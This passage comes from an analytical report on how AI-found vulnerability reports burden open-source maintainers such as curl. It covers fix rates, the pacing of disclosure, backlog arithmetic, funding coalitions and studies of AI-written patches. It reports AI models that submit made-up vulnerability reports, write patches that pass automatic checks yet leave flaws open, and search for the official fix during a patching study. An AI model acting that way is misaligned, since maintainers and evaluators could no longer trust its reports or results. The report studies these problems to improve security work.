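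Lbath and colleagues compared the share of reports that ended in a fix across several programs, including OSS-Fuzz, syzbot and Project Zero. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source projects that have signed up. Syzbot does similar work on the Linux kernel and emails its reports to the kernel's developers. Both services predate bug-finding with language models, as do the Project Zero reports in the comparison.

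| Program | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the project's workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, October 2026 | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, February 2026 | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days, 2019–2023 | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
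| Patch the Planet, November 2026 | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, firm-reviewed, November 2026 | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, direct, November 2026 | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne, June 2025 | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

(Their split of Anthropic's 5,087 reports differs by nine from the one on the company's dashboard.)

Maintainers fixed 25% of Anthropic's firm-reviewed findings and 5% of the direct ones. Lbath and colleagues warn against reading the table as evidence that human review makes a report five times as likely to lead to a fix, because the programs differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. Anthropic's own figures show roughly how large some of these differences are.

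Severity is probably the biggest difference between the reviewed and unreviewed findings. Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by May 22, according to its dashboard, as quoted in a message to a security mailing list. Of these, 467 had been reviewed and 1,129 had not. Anthropic estimated that 530 were high or critical, including 175 of the unreviewed ones. So about 76% of the reviewed findings were high or critical, compared with 16% of the unreviewed ones. A sensible maintainer would fix the reviewed findings sooner even if both sets of reports were equally well written.

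False reports matter too, because a maintainer can't fix a flaw that doesn't exist, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Excluding them would raise the direct share to 25% only if nearly four in five of the direct reports were false. The curl project found a rate close to that among the scanner reports it had assessed, but in the test of 97 findings, only one was invalid.

The direct reports don't look newer overall than the reviewed findings, and may even be older. By May 22, Anthropic had sent about a third of its November total of direct reports, but only about a quarter of its reviewed findings. This comparison is rough because duplicates were later removed. Age matters more when comparing programs, because Anthropic's totals include reports only days old, whereas OSS-Fuzz and syzbot give every report 90 days.

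The programs also differ in who receives their reports and how well they detect fixes. Project Zero reported largely to companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which have paid security staff, while many of Anthropic's reports go to volunteers. OSS-Fuzz detects fixes by rerunning the crashing input on new versions and checking whether the crash is gone. Anthropic has to search for fixes that maintainers released without an advisory, and thinks it misses some.

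The table still shows that even before language models wrote bulk reports, developers left most of them unfixed for months (syzbot's fixed share was 26%). OSS-Fuzz reached 71% with nearly 24,000 reports, so a large total doesn't by itself lead to a low share of fixes. But its projects had chosen to take part, and projects that sign up for a fuzzer probably fix bugs faster anyway.

Anthropic could measure the effect of human review directly, using projects willing to take both reviewed and unreviewed reports. It could send a random half of its findings after review and the other half as the model wrote them, then count the fixes in each group after 90 days. Because the split is random, the two groups would have about the same severity and mix of projects.

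### Two hundred flaws and ten a month

Suppose a finder has confirmed 200 flaws in one project, and the maintainer says they can handle at most ten reports a month. If the finder sends ten at the start of each month, the last of the 20 batches goes out 19 months after the first. If the finder sends them in random order, a flaw waits nine and a half months on average before the maintainer hears of it.

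A flaw that attackers are already using should go to the maintainers at once, outside the quota. Serious flaws that a stranger can reach in an ordinary installation should come next. If 30 of the 200 flaws are of high or critical severity, they fill the first three batches and wait one month on average.

The order of reporting matters a great deal if other people are searching the same code. At the old RAND rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, somebody else would find about nine of the 200 flaws before the finder reported them. At twenty times that rate, the illustrative figure used earlier, somebody else would find about 108. These would include about 16 of the 30 serious flaws if the finder reported in random order, but only about three if the finder reported the serious ones first. The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is surely wrong. A flaw that the model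 finds in nine runs out of ten is probably easier for another model to find than one it found only once, so between two equally severe flaws, the finder should first report the one the model found more often.

The finder can also shorten the queue. Suppose 60 of the 200 are the same missing size check, repeated in the code for different picture formats, and ten shared changes would fix them all. The finder can combine those 60 into ten reports, which leaves 150 to send. If tested patches let the maintainer handle 15 a month, the work takes ten months rather than 20.

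A monthly quota is also crude, because it doesn't adjust when the maintainer falls ill or goes on holiday. It may work better to limit the number of open reports and send a new one whenever the maintainer closes one. The average number of open reports equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays open. Anthropic said in May that high or critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so ten reports a month would mean about five open at a time. The true average patch time may be longer, since only 75 of 530 such flaws had a patch by then and the slow cases were presumably still open.

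The maintainer's limit also has to cover the combined reports from all finders. If four companies each send ten reports a month, the maintainer gets 40. CVE records from the first ten months of 2026 credit 10,326 distinct finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, according to Lbath and colleagues. Anthropic says it considers a maintainer's existing volume of reports when deciding whom to contact, but it can't see what other finders have sent, so it has to ask the maintainer.

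### The case against pacing

The objection to pacing reports is that the finder holds back some serious flaws in software people are using, while an attacker with a comparable model has no reason to wait. In the PHP case from the autumn of 2026, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, another firm, found it independently, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Anthropic itself wrote in November that it was seeing a higher rate of rediscovery and no longer believed that a flaw would stay private for 90 days. If 90 days is too long even when the maintainer is working on the flaw, it is hard to defend waiting 19 months to tell the maintainer about one.

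Reporting all 200 flaws at once would not get them fixed any sooner if the maintainer can still fix only ten a month, and it would start every deadline on the same day. Under Anthropic's policy for 2027, the longest standard deadline is 45 days, and by then the maintainer would have fixed about 15 flaws. Unless Anthropic granted extensions, it would be free to publish the other 185 or so with no fix available.

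That reply is right about repairs, but maintainers can do more than repair flaws one at a time. A maintainer who knows that 190 more reports are coming can ask for money or help, warn the Linux distributions, or remove a feature. If 40 of the flaws are in the code for a picture format that hardly anyone uses, a maintainer who knows about them all can protect most users from all 40 in one release by turning that format off by default.

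The finder should pace the detailed reports and be open about the total. With the first batch, the finder could send the maintainer a private summary of how many flaws are waiting, how serious they seem and which parts of the code they are in, and offer to send any of them early. A leaked summary would show an attacker where to look, but it would be much less dangerous than 200 working proofs of concept in a volunteer's mailbox.

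Pacing may also explain less of the silence than the objection implies. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed high or critical flaws still to report, more than the 530 it had already sent, and said it was trying to disclose them as quickly as possible. In November it was still short of capacity. Some flaws are held at a maintainer's request, which may be a good reason to wait, but Anthropic does not count these separately. For the rest, the maintainer may have time to fix the flaw now, but no one is available to write the report.

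## What the reports cost maintainers, and how capacity is added

Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of OpenSSF, told Axios in March 2026 that until recently a popular open-source project got an estimated two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. He suggested that each report might take a maintainer two to eight hours of unplanned work. On those figures, a popular project was already spending 4 to 24 hours a week on reports. By March, some projects were getting hundreds of reports at a time.

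### Workloads at curl, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel

curl has the fullest public record of its workload, because Daniel Stenberg writes about it on his blog and in a newsletter called *Daniel's week*. In September 2025 the project was getting three or four security reports a week. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described a security team of seven experienced maintainers, several of whom usually worked on each report, for anything from a few hours to several days.

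Most of those reports were wrong. Since April 2019 curl had run a bug bounty, a program that pays finders for confirmed vulnerabilities, and had paid over $100,000 for 87 of them. More than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Some reports were made up. One in his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), names a function that does not exist and includes a debugging session that never took place. curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

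Fewer reports came in at first, as Stenberg noted in *Daniel's week* for February 12, 2026. In March the number rose again, but now most of the reports were accurate. By April 22 they were coming in at about twice the 2025 rate, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them. He wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

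Good reports take more of a maintainer's time than bad ones, because someone has to fix each confirmed vulnerability, find out which release introduced it and explain it in an advisory. curl also copies its security fixes into older versions for paying customers. According to *Daniel's week* for October 16, 2026, the project published 24 CVE records for its October 14 release and applied 55 patches to three older versions, in a cycle of six weeks instead of the usual eight. One of the 24, which Anthropic had reported, was the project's first high-severity vulnerability in three years.

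Over the next weekend and the days after it, curl received about ten new reports a day. Stenberg spent most of that week sorting them, and by October 24 the project had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to fix and announce, according to that day's *Daniel's week*. He wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding few months had involved AI to some extent. In the week before *Daniel's week* for November 21, 2026, curl received only eight reports, none of them a vulnerability, compared with about 70 a week at the October rate.

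The number of vulnerabilities curl has published in 2026 far exceeds its own forecasts. In April Stenberg expected about 50 for the year, and in May the project projected 55. *Daniel's week* for September 18 lists 45 published by then. The October release added 24, and *Daniel's week* for December 5 lists 19 more for the release due on December 9, which would bring the total to about 88.

curl has also finished assessing the 45 findings that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent on November 5, which VulnCheck had been able to count only in part. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were bugs with no security effect. Three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so that the suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. In all, 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something worth fixing, but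 as security reports eight out of nine failed. Even the useful ones made work, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on November 18. When another 25 low-severity findings arrived in early December, the project put them aside until after its release.

OpenSSL's team told Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026 that its security inbox had gone from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. The Linux kernel has had particular trouble with duplicates. In May its founder, Linus Torvalds, called the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. A maintainer has to read each report to find out whether it is a duplicate. The kernel's practice of treating AI-found bugs as already public should help.

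Projects that complain in public may not be typical. On October 26, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) described a broader Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents said about one in four incoming code changes were low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers of those large projects worried most about burnout, while those of smaller projects worried more about code quality. About a third of projects had a formal policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them.

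The survey covered proposed code changes, known as pull requests, so it doesn't measure how many vulnerability reports projects receive. Its category also combines careless changes with good ones written with AI, and the figures are maintainers' own estimates. Still, the survey suggests that the extra load is common in large projects and that much of it comes through pull requests, which counts of vulnerability reports would miss.

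### The arithmetic of a backlog

When reports arrive faster than a team can clear them, the backlog grows by the difference between the two rates. For example, a hypothetical project gets 70 reports a month, each takes four hours, and its volunteers have a total of 120 hours a month. They can clear 30 reports a month, so the backlog grows by 40 a month and reaches 240 after six months. If the team takes reports in order, one that arrives then will wait eight months.

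To stop the backlog from growing, the project could find another 160 hours a month (about one full-time person), cut the time per report to about an hour and 43 minutes, or turn away 40 reports a month. Spotting duplicates quickly would not be enough on its own. If 30% of the reports are repeats and a maintainer can dismiss each in half an hour, the monthly work falls from 280 hours to about 207, still far more than the 120 available. Matching the arrival rate would only hold the backlog at 240 reports. To clear it within a year, the team would have to handle 90 reports a month.

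A team that can handle the average number of reports can still fall behind, because reports come in waves. In the week covered by *Daniel's week* for September 13, 2026, Stenberg emptied curl's inbox and wrote advisories for thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities, and then the next wave left him with half a dozen new reports to assess. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and handling times, a report takes an average of 1/(*c* − *a*) months from arrival to completion, where *a* is the number of reports that arrive each month and *c* is the number the team can clear. If 70 reports arrive each month, the average is a month for a team that can clear 71, six days for a team that can clear 75, and one day for a team that can clear 100. A project therefore needs some spare capacity, even though it may seem wasteful in a quiet week.

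Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, builds a fuller model around the same comparison. It concerns a company that repairs flaws in its own systems, but the queue would work the same way in an open-source project. The rate at which flaws needing action arrive is

*a* = θ · *k* · α · *A* · *q* · *U*

Here *U* is the number of flaws nobody has found yet, *A* is the amount of exposed code and services, and α and *q* describe how hard and how well people searched before AI. *k* is how many times faster AI makes the search, and θ is the share of discoveries that need action. The backlog stays stable only if *a* is below the repair capacity, which Faghani calls μ. A team that can repair 30 flaws a month and used to receive nine can tolerate a speed-up of at most 30/9, or about 3.3, whereas OpenSSL's messages rose by a factor of nearly eight.

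The pool *U* changes size as new code adds flaws at some rate η, discovery removes them, and clean-up or deletion of old code removes others at a rate χ before anyone finds them. The pool stops shrinking when discoveries equal η − χ, and arrivals then settle at θ(η − χ), which does not depend on the speed-up *k*. On these assumptions, AI causes a temporary surge as it finds old flaws sooner, and afterwards the workload depends on how many flaws programmers add. A project would need a lot of help during the surge and a smaller amount permanently.

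That is encouraging, but it assumes that better models only search the same pool faster. They may also enlarge the pool by finding kinds of flaws that earlier models could not recognize, and AI-written code may raise η. In his October slides, Stenberg predicts that the load will keep rising as the tools improve, though he thinks the wave will probably slow eventually.

Faghani also assumes that sorting gets worse when a team has too much to do. Sorting quality stays at 1 until *L*, the number of arrivals divided by the number the team can sort, exceeds 1, and then falls to 1/(1 + γ(*L* − 1)). When *L* is 2 and γ is 1, quality drops to a half, and the model then counts every unrepaired flaw as twice as dangerous, because serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. Nobody has measured γ. *L* includes only findings that need action, so a false report takes up no sorting time in the model. That would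 leave out most of the work for curl in 2025, when fewer than one report in twenty was a real vulnerability.

Faghani tests the model on invented networks of 260 systems over 70 time steps, so the results are evidence of how the model behaves and reveal little about real companies. They also fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that, in networks with a few heavily connected hubs, separating systems from one another can reduce the spread of attacks more than faster repair does. In the reported run for such a network, with discovery eight times faster, doubling repair capacity gave a lower risk score than separation did (0.66 against 0.83), and doing both lowered it only slightly further, to 0.62.

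### Turning work away

Ending curl's bounty removed the reward for sending guesses, but it did not reduce the project's load for long. Payment also doesn't fully explain why curl received so many bad reports. HackerOne, which hosted the program, compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. In the year before curl stopped paying, its reports rose sharply while theirs stayed flat or fell slightly. Invented reports had mostly disappeared by spring, but the models improved during the same months, so it is hard to say how much ending the bounty helped. Stenberg also considered charging people to submit reports, but decided against it because collecting small international payments would add work and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

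A project can also require a working proof of concept. In curl's worst year, that would have exposed invented flaws immediately. This filter is weaker now because models usually produce good proofs of concept, which Stenberg says takes only a prompt or two. A proof of concept also doesn't show whether a problem matters, and the problems reported to curl often don't. Many recent reports depend on strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use.

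curl's boldest experiment was to stop accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced the closure two weeks ahead, exempted customers with support contracts and moved the next release back by two weeks. Afterwards he wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers had felt relief within days and returned to work they had neglected. One person sent a report to his private address, and he ignored it.

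At more than one report a day, the pause should have held back at least 30. Yet three weeks after reopening, reports were arriving only slowly, according to *Daniel's week* for August 23, 2026. A long queue had formed by early September, but *Daniel's week* for September 5, 2026 attributes most of it to the security firm AISLE, and the project had again stopped assessing reports for a few days before a release. So finders don't seem to have simply saved July's reports for August. It is less clear whether the closure harmed users. Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had benefited, but he did not yet know. As an organization that issues CVE records, curl must answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg was prepared to leave any such case to the organization above curl in the CVE system, but none came up.

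Since October 26 curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, keeping only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) expected this to spread the work of assessing reports and checking fixes among more people, without reducing the total. Over the last few years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions as less than high, so nearly all reports now go through the public tracker. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that each report starts with a label marking it for assessment, and that anyone may comment before the maintainers replace the label with a severity or with "none".

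Public reports let attackers read about a flaw before the fix is out. Stenberg accepts this risk for flaws he considers "not terrible". He also thinks a finder is unlikely to post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because finders almost never understate what they have found. More than 50 public reports had arrived by *Daniel's week* for November 14, 2026, and a week later he wrote that volunteers were picking up the new issues and returning with fixes. By then curl had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Reviewing their work takes more of his time. The approach probably suits curl better than most projects, because curl is famous. If the volunteer with the image library did the same, attackers might be the only people who read the reports.

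A project can also narrow its threat model, so that fewer bugs count as vulnerabilities. curl's maintainers have raised the bar for "low" severity and now classify unlikely or harmless cases as plain bugs. They considered dismissing everything of low severity, but the CVE program has an appeals process, and if curl refused a record for a real vulnerability, another organization would issue one. With the higher bar, users and maintainers get fewer advisories about problems that will probably never affect anyone. Stenberg acknowledges that the stricter standard also explains part of the scanner's poor result, so the 11% confirmed in November isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% in April.

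Dropping old features removes code that could lead to more reports. In September curl dropped support for TLS-SRP, a way of logging in over encrypted connections, and Stenberg's notes on that release list several more features for removal. By mid-November curl had dropped one of them, NTLM, an old Microsoft login system. The project had announced that removal long before, so the flood of reports wasn't the only reason. Outside decisions can also force a removal. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, have said they will stop work on it in April 2027, and curl may drop support for it that summer unless a new team takes over.

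### Money, staff and models

Open-source funding is very uneven. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation took in $2.4 million (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). curl belongs to no umbrella organization and depends largely on companies that buy support. Only customers get its newest product, Rock-solid curl, which consists of older releases with all known vulnerabilities fixed. That income pays maintainers, but earning it takes some of their time. In August, Stenberg spent a week, with a colleague's help, copying 93 fixes into three old versions.

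Some finders contribute staff time instead of money. In June, a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week examining curl as part of the firm's work with OpenAI. The engineer found 22 issues, and curl's maintainers had accepted one as a vulnerability by the June 12, 2026 edition of *Daniel's week*. The engineer's time was a real contribution, but it went into finding flaws and gave the maintainers 22 more issues to review.

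AISLE has given more help with the repairs. In September it sent curl 160 bugs it had found while looking for vulnerabilities, many with patches, and said that they were not security problems. The maintainers could fix whichever ones they wanted, in any order and with no deadline. Most of the scanner's 45 findings were also ordinary bugs, but they arrived labelled as vulnerabilities, so the team had to assess each one before treating it as an ordinary bug. By late September, AISLE employee Joshua Rogers had become the fourth most frequent author of changes to curl in 2026, according to *Daniel's week* for September 25, 2026.

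AI companies also offer their models. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation as part of Project Glasswing, according to a comment by Stenberg quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Neither Anthropic nor the foundation seems to have published how many maintainer hours this has saved. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four maintainers used AI tools to help check contributions, and people who used AI said it cut review time by more than 40%. If AI cut the time spent on vulnerability reports by 40%, the four hours per report in the invented example would fall to 2.4. The team could then clear 50 reports a month, but the backlog would still grow by 20 a month. The savings also shrink on difficult work, and about one developer in five said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

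### The new coalitions

Between May and July 2026, companies announced at least five joint efforts to handle the flood of vulnerabilities, not counting the US government's program, Gold Eagle. The table shows what Infosecurity Magazine reported about them around September. A dash means the magazine gave no figure or result.

| Effort | Members or customers | Contributions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
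| Akrites (Linux Foundation) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS, Citi, Vodafone and others | One to ten engineers from each member, plus fees | Thousands of reports received, about 30% of them duplicates |
| Athena (Chainguard) | 19 listed partners, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Docker | – | Over 40,000 vulnerabilities "processed" by early July |
| Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) | Early customers include Bank of America, JPMorganChase and Visa | $5 billion and 20,000 engineers | – |
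| OSERA (financial firms) | Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, RBC and TD Bank | – | Four Java frameworks patched in a pilot with three banks |
| Open Secure AI Alliance (NVIDIA) | The largest membership of the five | – | Proposed guidelines for sharing AI security findings |

Akrites is the effort most directly aimed at reducing maintainers' workload. Its staff are to collect reports from AI companies and other members, prioritize them, reproduce each flaw, merge duplicates, agree on an embargo with the project, and then send the maintainer a tested patch to review. Finders who want Akrites's help must supply a patch themselves. Robinson, who is also its technology chief, said the system could take in tens of thousands of reports and produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day.

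Maintainers would still have to review those patches. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report is slow, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. So a trustworthy verdict should save a maintainer more time than a patch. In the invented example, if Akrites' checking cut the time per report from four hours to an hour and a half, 70 reports would take 105 hours and the volunteers could keep up. If the maintainers didn't trust the verdicts and repeated the work, they would save almost no time. Akrites could publish the median time maintainers spend on its reports, which would be more informative than the number of patches it sends.

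Some projects have nobody to review a patch. Robinson estimates that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use, and he is trying to find new maintainers for them.

Athena and Lightwell serve their members and customers first. Athena's members pool the flaws they find, and Chainguard patches them privately and gives members repaired versions before the flaws become public. The coalition then coordinates disclosure to the original projects. Chainguard's figure of 40,000 processed vulnerabilities doesn't show how many fixes those projects have accepted. If even a tenth of those vulnerabilities each took a maintainer four hours, the work would total 16,000 hours, or about eight people working for a year. Lightwell prepares fixes for the exact versions its customers run, though Red Hat says it coordinates with the original projects to make the fixes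 acceptable to them.

Lightwell's numbers are by far the largest, but its $5 billion and 20,000 engineers may well describe much of the same contribution. Divided among the engineers, the money comes to $250,000 each, roughly what an engineer might cost for a year or so. OSERA's pilot is small, but it at least produced working patches. OSERA released some of them to members first, and it maintains public copies of the software where the original project can't take the fix.

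Garrity, whose firm VulnCheck has not joined any of the five projects, told Infosecurity Magazine that announcing such a project is much easier than coordinating disclosure on a large scale, and that public evidence of disclosures will show whether they work. He is right to wait for that evidence, given the results so far, but all five projects were only months old and Akrites had not yet opened its automated intake.

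### Who should pay for repairs

A Harvard Business School paper estimates that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source. Zorz cites the estimate from a policy article for the Association for Computing Machinery. Most users of open-source software pay nothing towards its upkeep. Apple has shipped curl with its computers for 25 years but, according to Stenberg, has never sponsored the project or bought support.

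Appeals to these companies' self-interest haven't worked very well. During the July pause, anyone worried about curl could have bought a support contract and kept access to its security team, but no new customer did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. But some may not have heard about the pause, and others may have expected someone else to pay, since a fix for one user is normally a fix for everyone. This free-rider problem gives each company a reason not to pay even if it is very worried.

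Paid backports and members-only patches get around the problem because companies that don't pay don't get them. They bring in money that appeals for donations have not raised. But people who can't pay stay vulnerable for longer, which puts them at risk if attackers can find the same flaws. IBM has partly addressed this by offering one of Lightwell's services free to over 185 universities and 100 charities and research institutes.

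There is also a case for charging the companies whose models find the flaws, because flaws are now much cheaper to find than to check. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells security products. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have cost $128,000 in labor, about 400 times the price of the scan. When a finder sends unchecked results to a volunteer, the volunteer does the review unpaid. AI companies also benefit from the discoveries, which help them advertise what their models can do.

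The argument against making finders pay for repairs is that they didn't create the flaws. Programmers did, sometimes decades ago, and attackers could find them too. curl used to pay at least $1,150 on average for a confirmed vulnerability, and Anthropic and others now report them for free. A company that had to pay for every repair might report fewer flaws, or report none and leave others to find them. Stenberg himself says every real problem reported makes curl better, and his project asked to join the scanner program.

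But maintainers have to spend time on a report even when they get it for free. Most of the scanner's reports to curl described ordinary bugs that nobody had run into, and the team might have preferred to spend its time on something else.

The fairest division would have each party cover the costs it controls. An AI company decides how many reports to send and how carefully to check them, so it should do the checking or fund it unless a project has asked for raw findings. The companies that build products on the software should pay for its ordinary upkeep, including the repair of old flaws, because they benefit whether a person, a model or an attacker finds the next one. Akrites comes fairly close to this, since AI companies and large users both contribute engineers, but it doesn't clearly provide for paying the maintainers who review what those engineers send.

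Funding also takes time to add capacity. When Stenberg asked companies in May to fund more curl developers, he said it was already a little late for the short term because the team had no time to spare. A new maintainer has to learn the code, and the people who could teach them are busy with reports. Robinson worries about the longer term, because companies came together to fix the problem after Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw made public in 2014, and after several similar scares, but then moved on. If Faghani's model is even roughly right, new code will keep introducing flaws after this surge has passed, so a project that hires someone with a one-year grant will still need money to pay them in the second year.

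## Writing and checking the fixes

After a maintainer confirms a flaw, a model can draft a fix for a few dollars, but checking that the fix is correct costs far more. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 22, 2026), published after the first week of the firm's program with OpenAI, lists writing a patch that a maintainer will accept among the expensive parts of security work.

### What a correct fix has to do

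Lbath and colleagues count a patch as correct if it removes the vulnerability's root cause without breaking the software, and the maintainer or an independent reviewer confirms this. A patch that stops the proof of concept and passes the project's tests meets only the minimum.

The image library from the earlier example can show the difference. Its faulty code might look like this, with all the numbers held in 32 bits:

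```c
uint32_t size = width * height;
unsigned char *pixels = malloc(size);
```

The oversized picture is 65,537 pixels wide and 65,536 high, so `size` wraps around to 65,536. The crash log shows the first row running one byte past the end of the reserved memory. A programmer or a model working from that log might add a check that a row fits:

```c
if (size < width)
    return ERROR;
```

The library now rejects the oversized picture, and ordinary pictures still load. But an attacker can swap the two dimensions. In a picture 65,536 wide and 65,537 high, `size` wraps to the same number, the first row fits exactly, and the second row lands outside the reserved memory. The flaw is still there. A proper fix computes the true pixel count before anything can wrap:

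```c
uint64_t count = (uint64_t)width * height;
if (count > MAX_PIXELS)
    return ERROR;
```

Even with this version, the photo app will refuse pictures from an ordinary 12-megapixel phone camera if the programmer sets `MAX_PIXELS` to ten million.

The same mistake may occur elsewhere in the code. Ramachandran, Csikor and Divakaran (2026) describe in *DRISHTI* an audit of free5GC, open-source software for running 5G phone networks. They patched one place where a message could make the program reserve far too much memory, but the program still misbehaved under load. They found 45 places with the same pattern in the same library, eight of which a phone could reach before logging in. The released fix for another free5GC flaw stopped the crash, but they found two coding errors in it that kept an extra safety check from running.

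Finally, a project that supports older versions has to adapt the fix to each of them, which is called backporting. Old code may differ enough that the patch no longer applies. Trail of Bits (2026) uses AI agents to draft backports and reports that a simple one still takes about 30 minutes of human attention and a complicated one around three hours, not counting regression testing and the maintainer's review.

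### How a model repairs a flaw

The model first has to find the cause, which may be far from the line where the program crashed. It needs the relevant code in its input. Team Atlanta, a group that competed in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had a model try 20 times to patch a flaw in the nginx web server, and only five patches compiled. When the team added two missing type definitions to the input, 18 of 20 compiled.

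The model then drafts a patch, and software applies it, compiles the program, runs the project's tests and replays the proof of concept. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model received the error message after any failure and got up to three attempts.

Trail of Bits released a tool in October that adds a third run. The original code must fail on the proof of concept, the patched code must pass, and the code must fail again once the tool removes the patch. This rules out the possibility that some other change in the test setup stopped the crash. The row check in the image library would still pass all three runs. The tool therefore also has the model identify which security rule the flaw broke (here, that the reserved memory must hold every pixel) and write a patch that enforces it. A companion tool then uses a running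 copy of the software as an ordinary user would, to find anything the patch broke.

Review comes next. According to AppSec Santa (2026), before a Chrome developer looks at a fix, one Google agent writes several candidate patches, a second chooses among them, and others write tests. Choosing among several patches seems to help. Team Atlanta gave a model patches from different agents that had all passed the automatic checks and asked it to pick the best. The patches it chose matched or beat those from the best single agent, and choosing from three candidates worked about as well as choosing from ten. The last step is the merge, when a maintainer accepts the patch into the project.

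### Results on test flaws

Early attempts to fix flaws with AI rarely worked. Meta (2025) cites a Google report in which a model fixed 15% of a set of crashes found by fuzzing. DARPA's challenge, which ended in August 2025, then showed that software could find and patch flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source projects, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. According to Ramachandran and colleagues, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68% of those, or about 58% of the total, at an average cost of $152 per task.

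Team Atlanta later tested ten combinations of models and agent software, current as of February 2026, on 63 crashes from the final. The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 crashes (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%). In an earlier study of the same crashes, a 2025 model correctly fixed 33 (52%).

Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, depending on the combination. The reviewers sorted these 145 patches by type of mistake, counting some under two types. The most common mistake, with 55 entries, was changing what the program normally does, for instance by leaving a function early and skipping work it should have done. Another 38 entries were for treating the symptom, like the row check in the image library, and 28 were for adding a check that was too weak. For one variant of a flaw in the logging library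 Log4j, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to a list of supposedly safe protocols, when the right fix was to turn the feature off.

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) reports a lower figure. Of 319 AI-written patches for 64 known Java vulnerabilities, only 24.8% passed all security and functionality tests, and 51.4% failed both kinds of test.

### The FLAWED study

The most disputed numbers come from *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper from the password manager company 1Password. It first appeared on August 6 and was updated on October 26. The paper uses the term FLAWED, short for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects", for bad patches.

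Keith Hoodlet and his co-authors tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities, including one each in the Linux kernel, Chrome and the Exim mail server. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they wanted severe flaws less than two months old, so that the models could not have memorized the fixes. They also required flaws whose complete fix changed several files, functions or code paths. Each model wrote 540 patches per flaw, using nine prompts, some containing wrong information, in three setups. The researchers threw out 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model had searched for the official fix.

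Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% closed the flaw without changing anything else important. Another 20.1% closed it but altered unrelated behavior, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The most common failure by far was still letting attackers in, at 49.3% of all patches according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. CyberScoop reported an overall success rate of 47%, close to the first two groups combined. So about half the patches failed if only security counts, and about three-quarters failed by the study's own definition, which also requires that a patch not break anything.

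More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, for example, user input could reach a component that runs it as code. Both models often filtered out suspicious characters, which stopped the known attack but left the dangerous component in place, where a different attack could exploit it. The correct fix replaces that component with a restricted version.

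The quality of the report mattered too. The models produced a clean fix 31% of the time with carefully checked guidance and 15% of the time with wrong guidance. If a finder misdiagnoses the flaw and the maintainer hands the report to a model, the mistake may halve the chance of a good fix.

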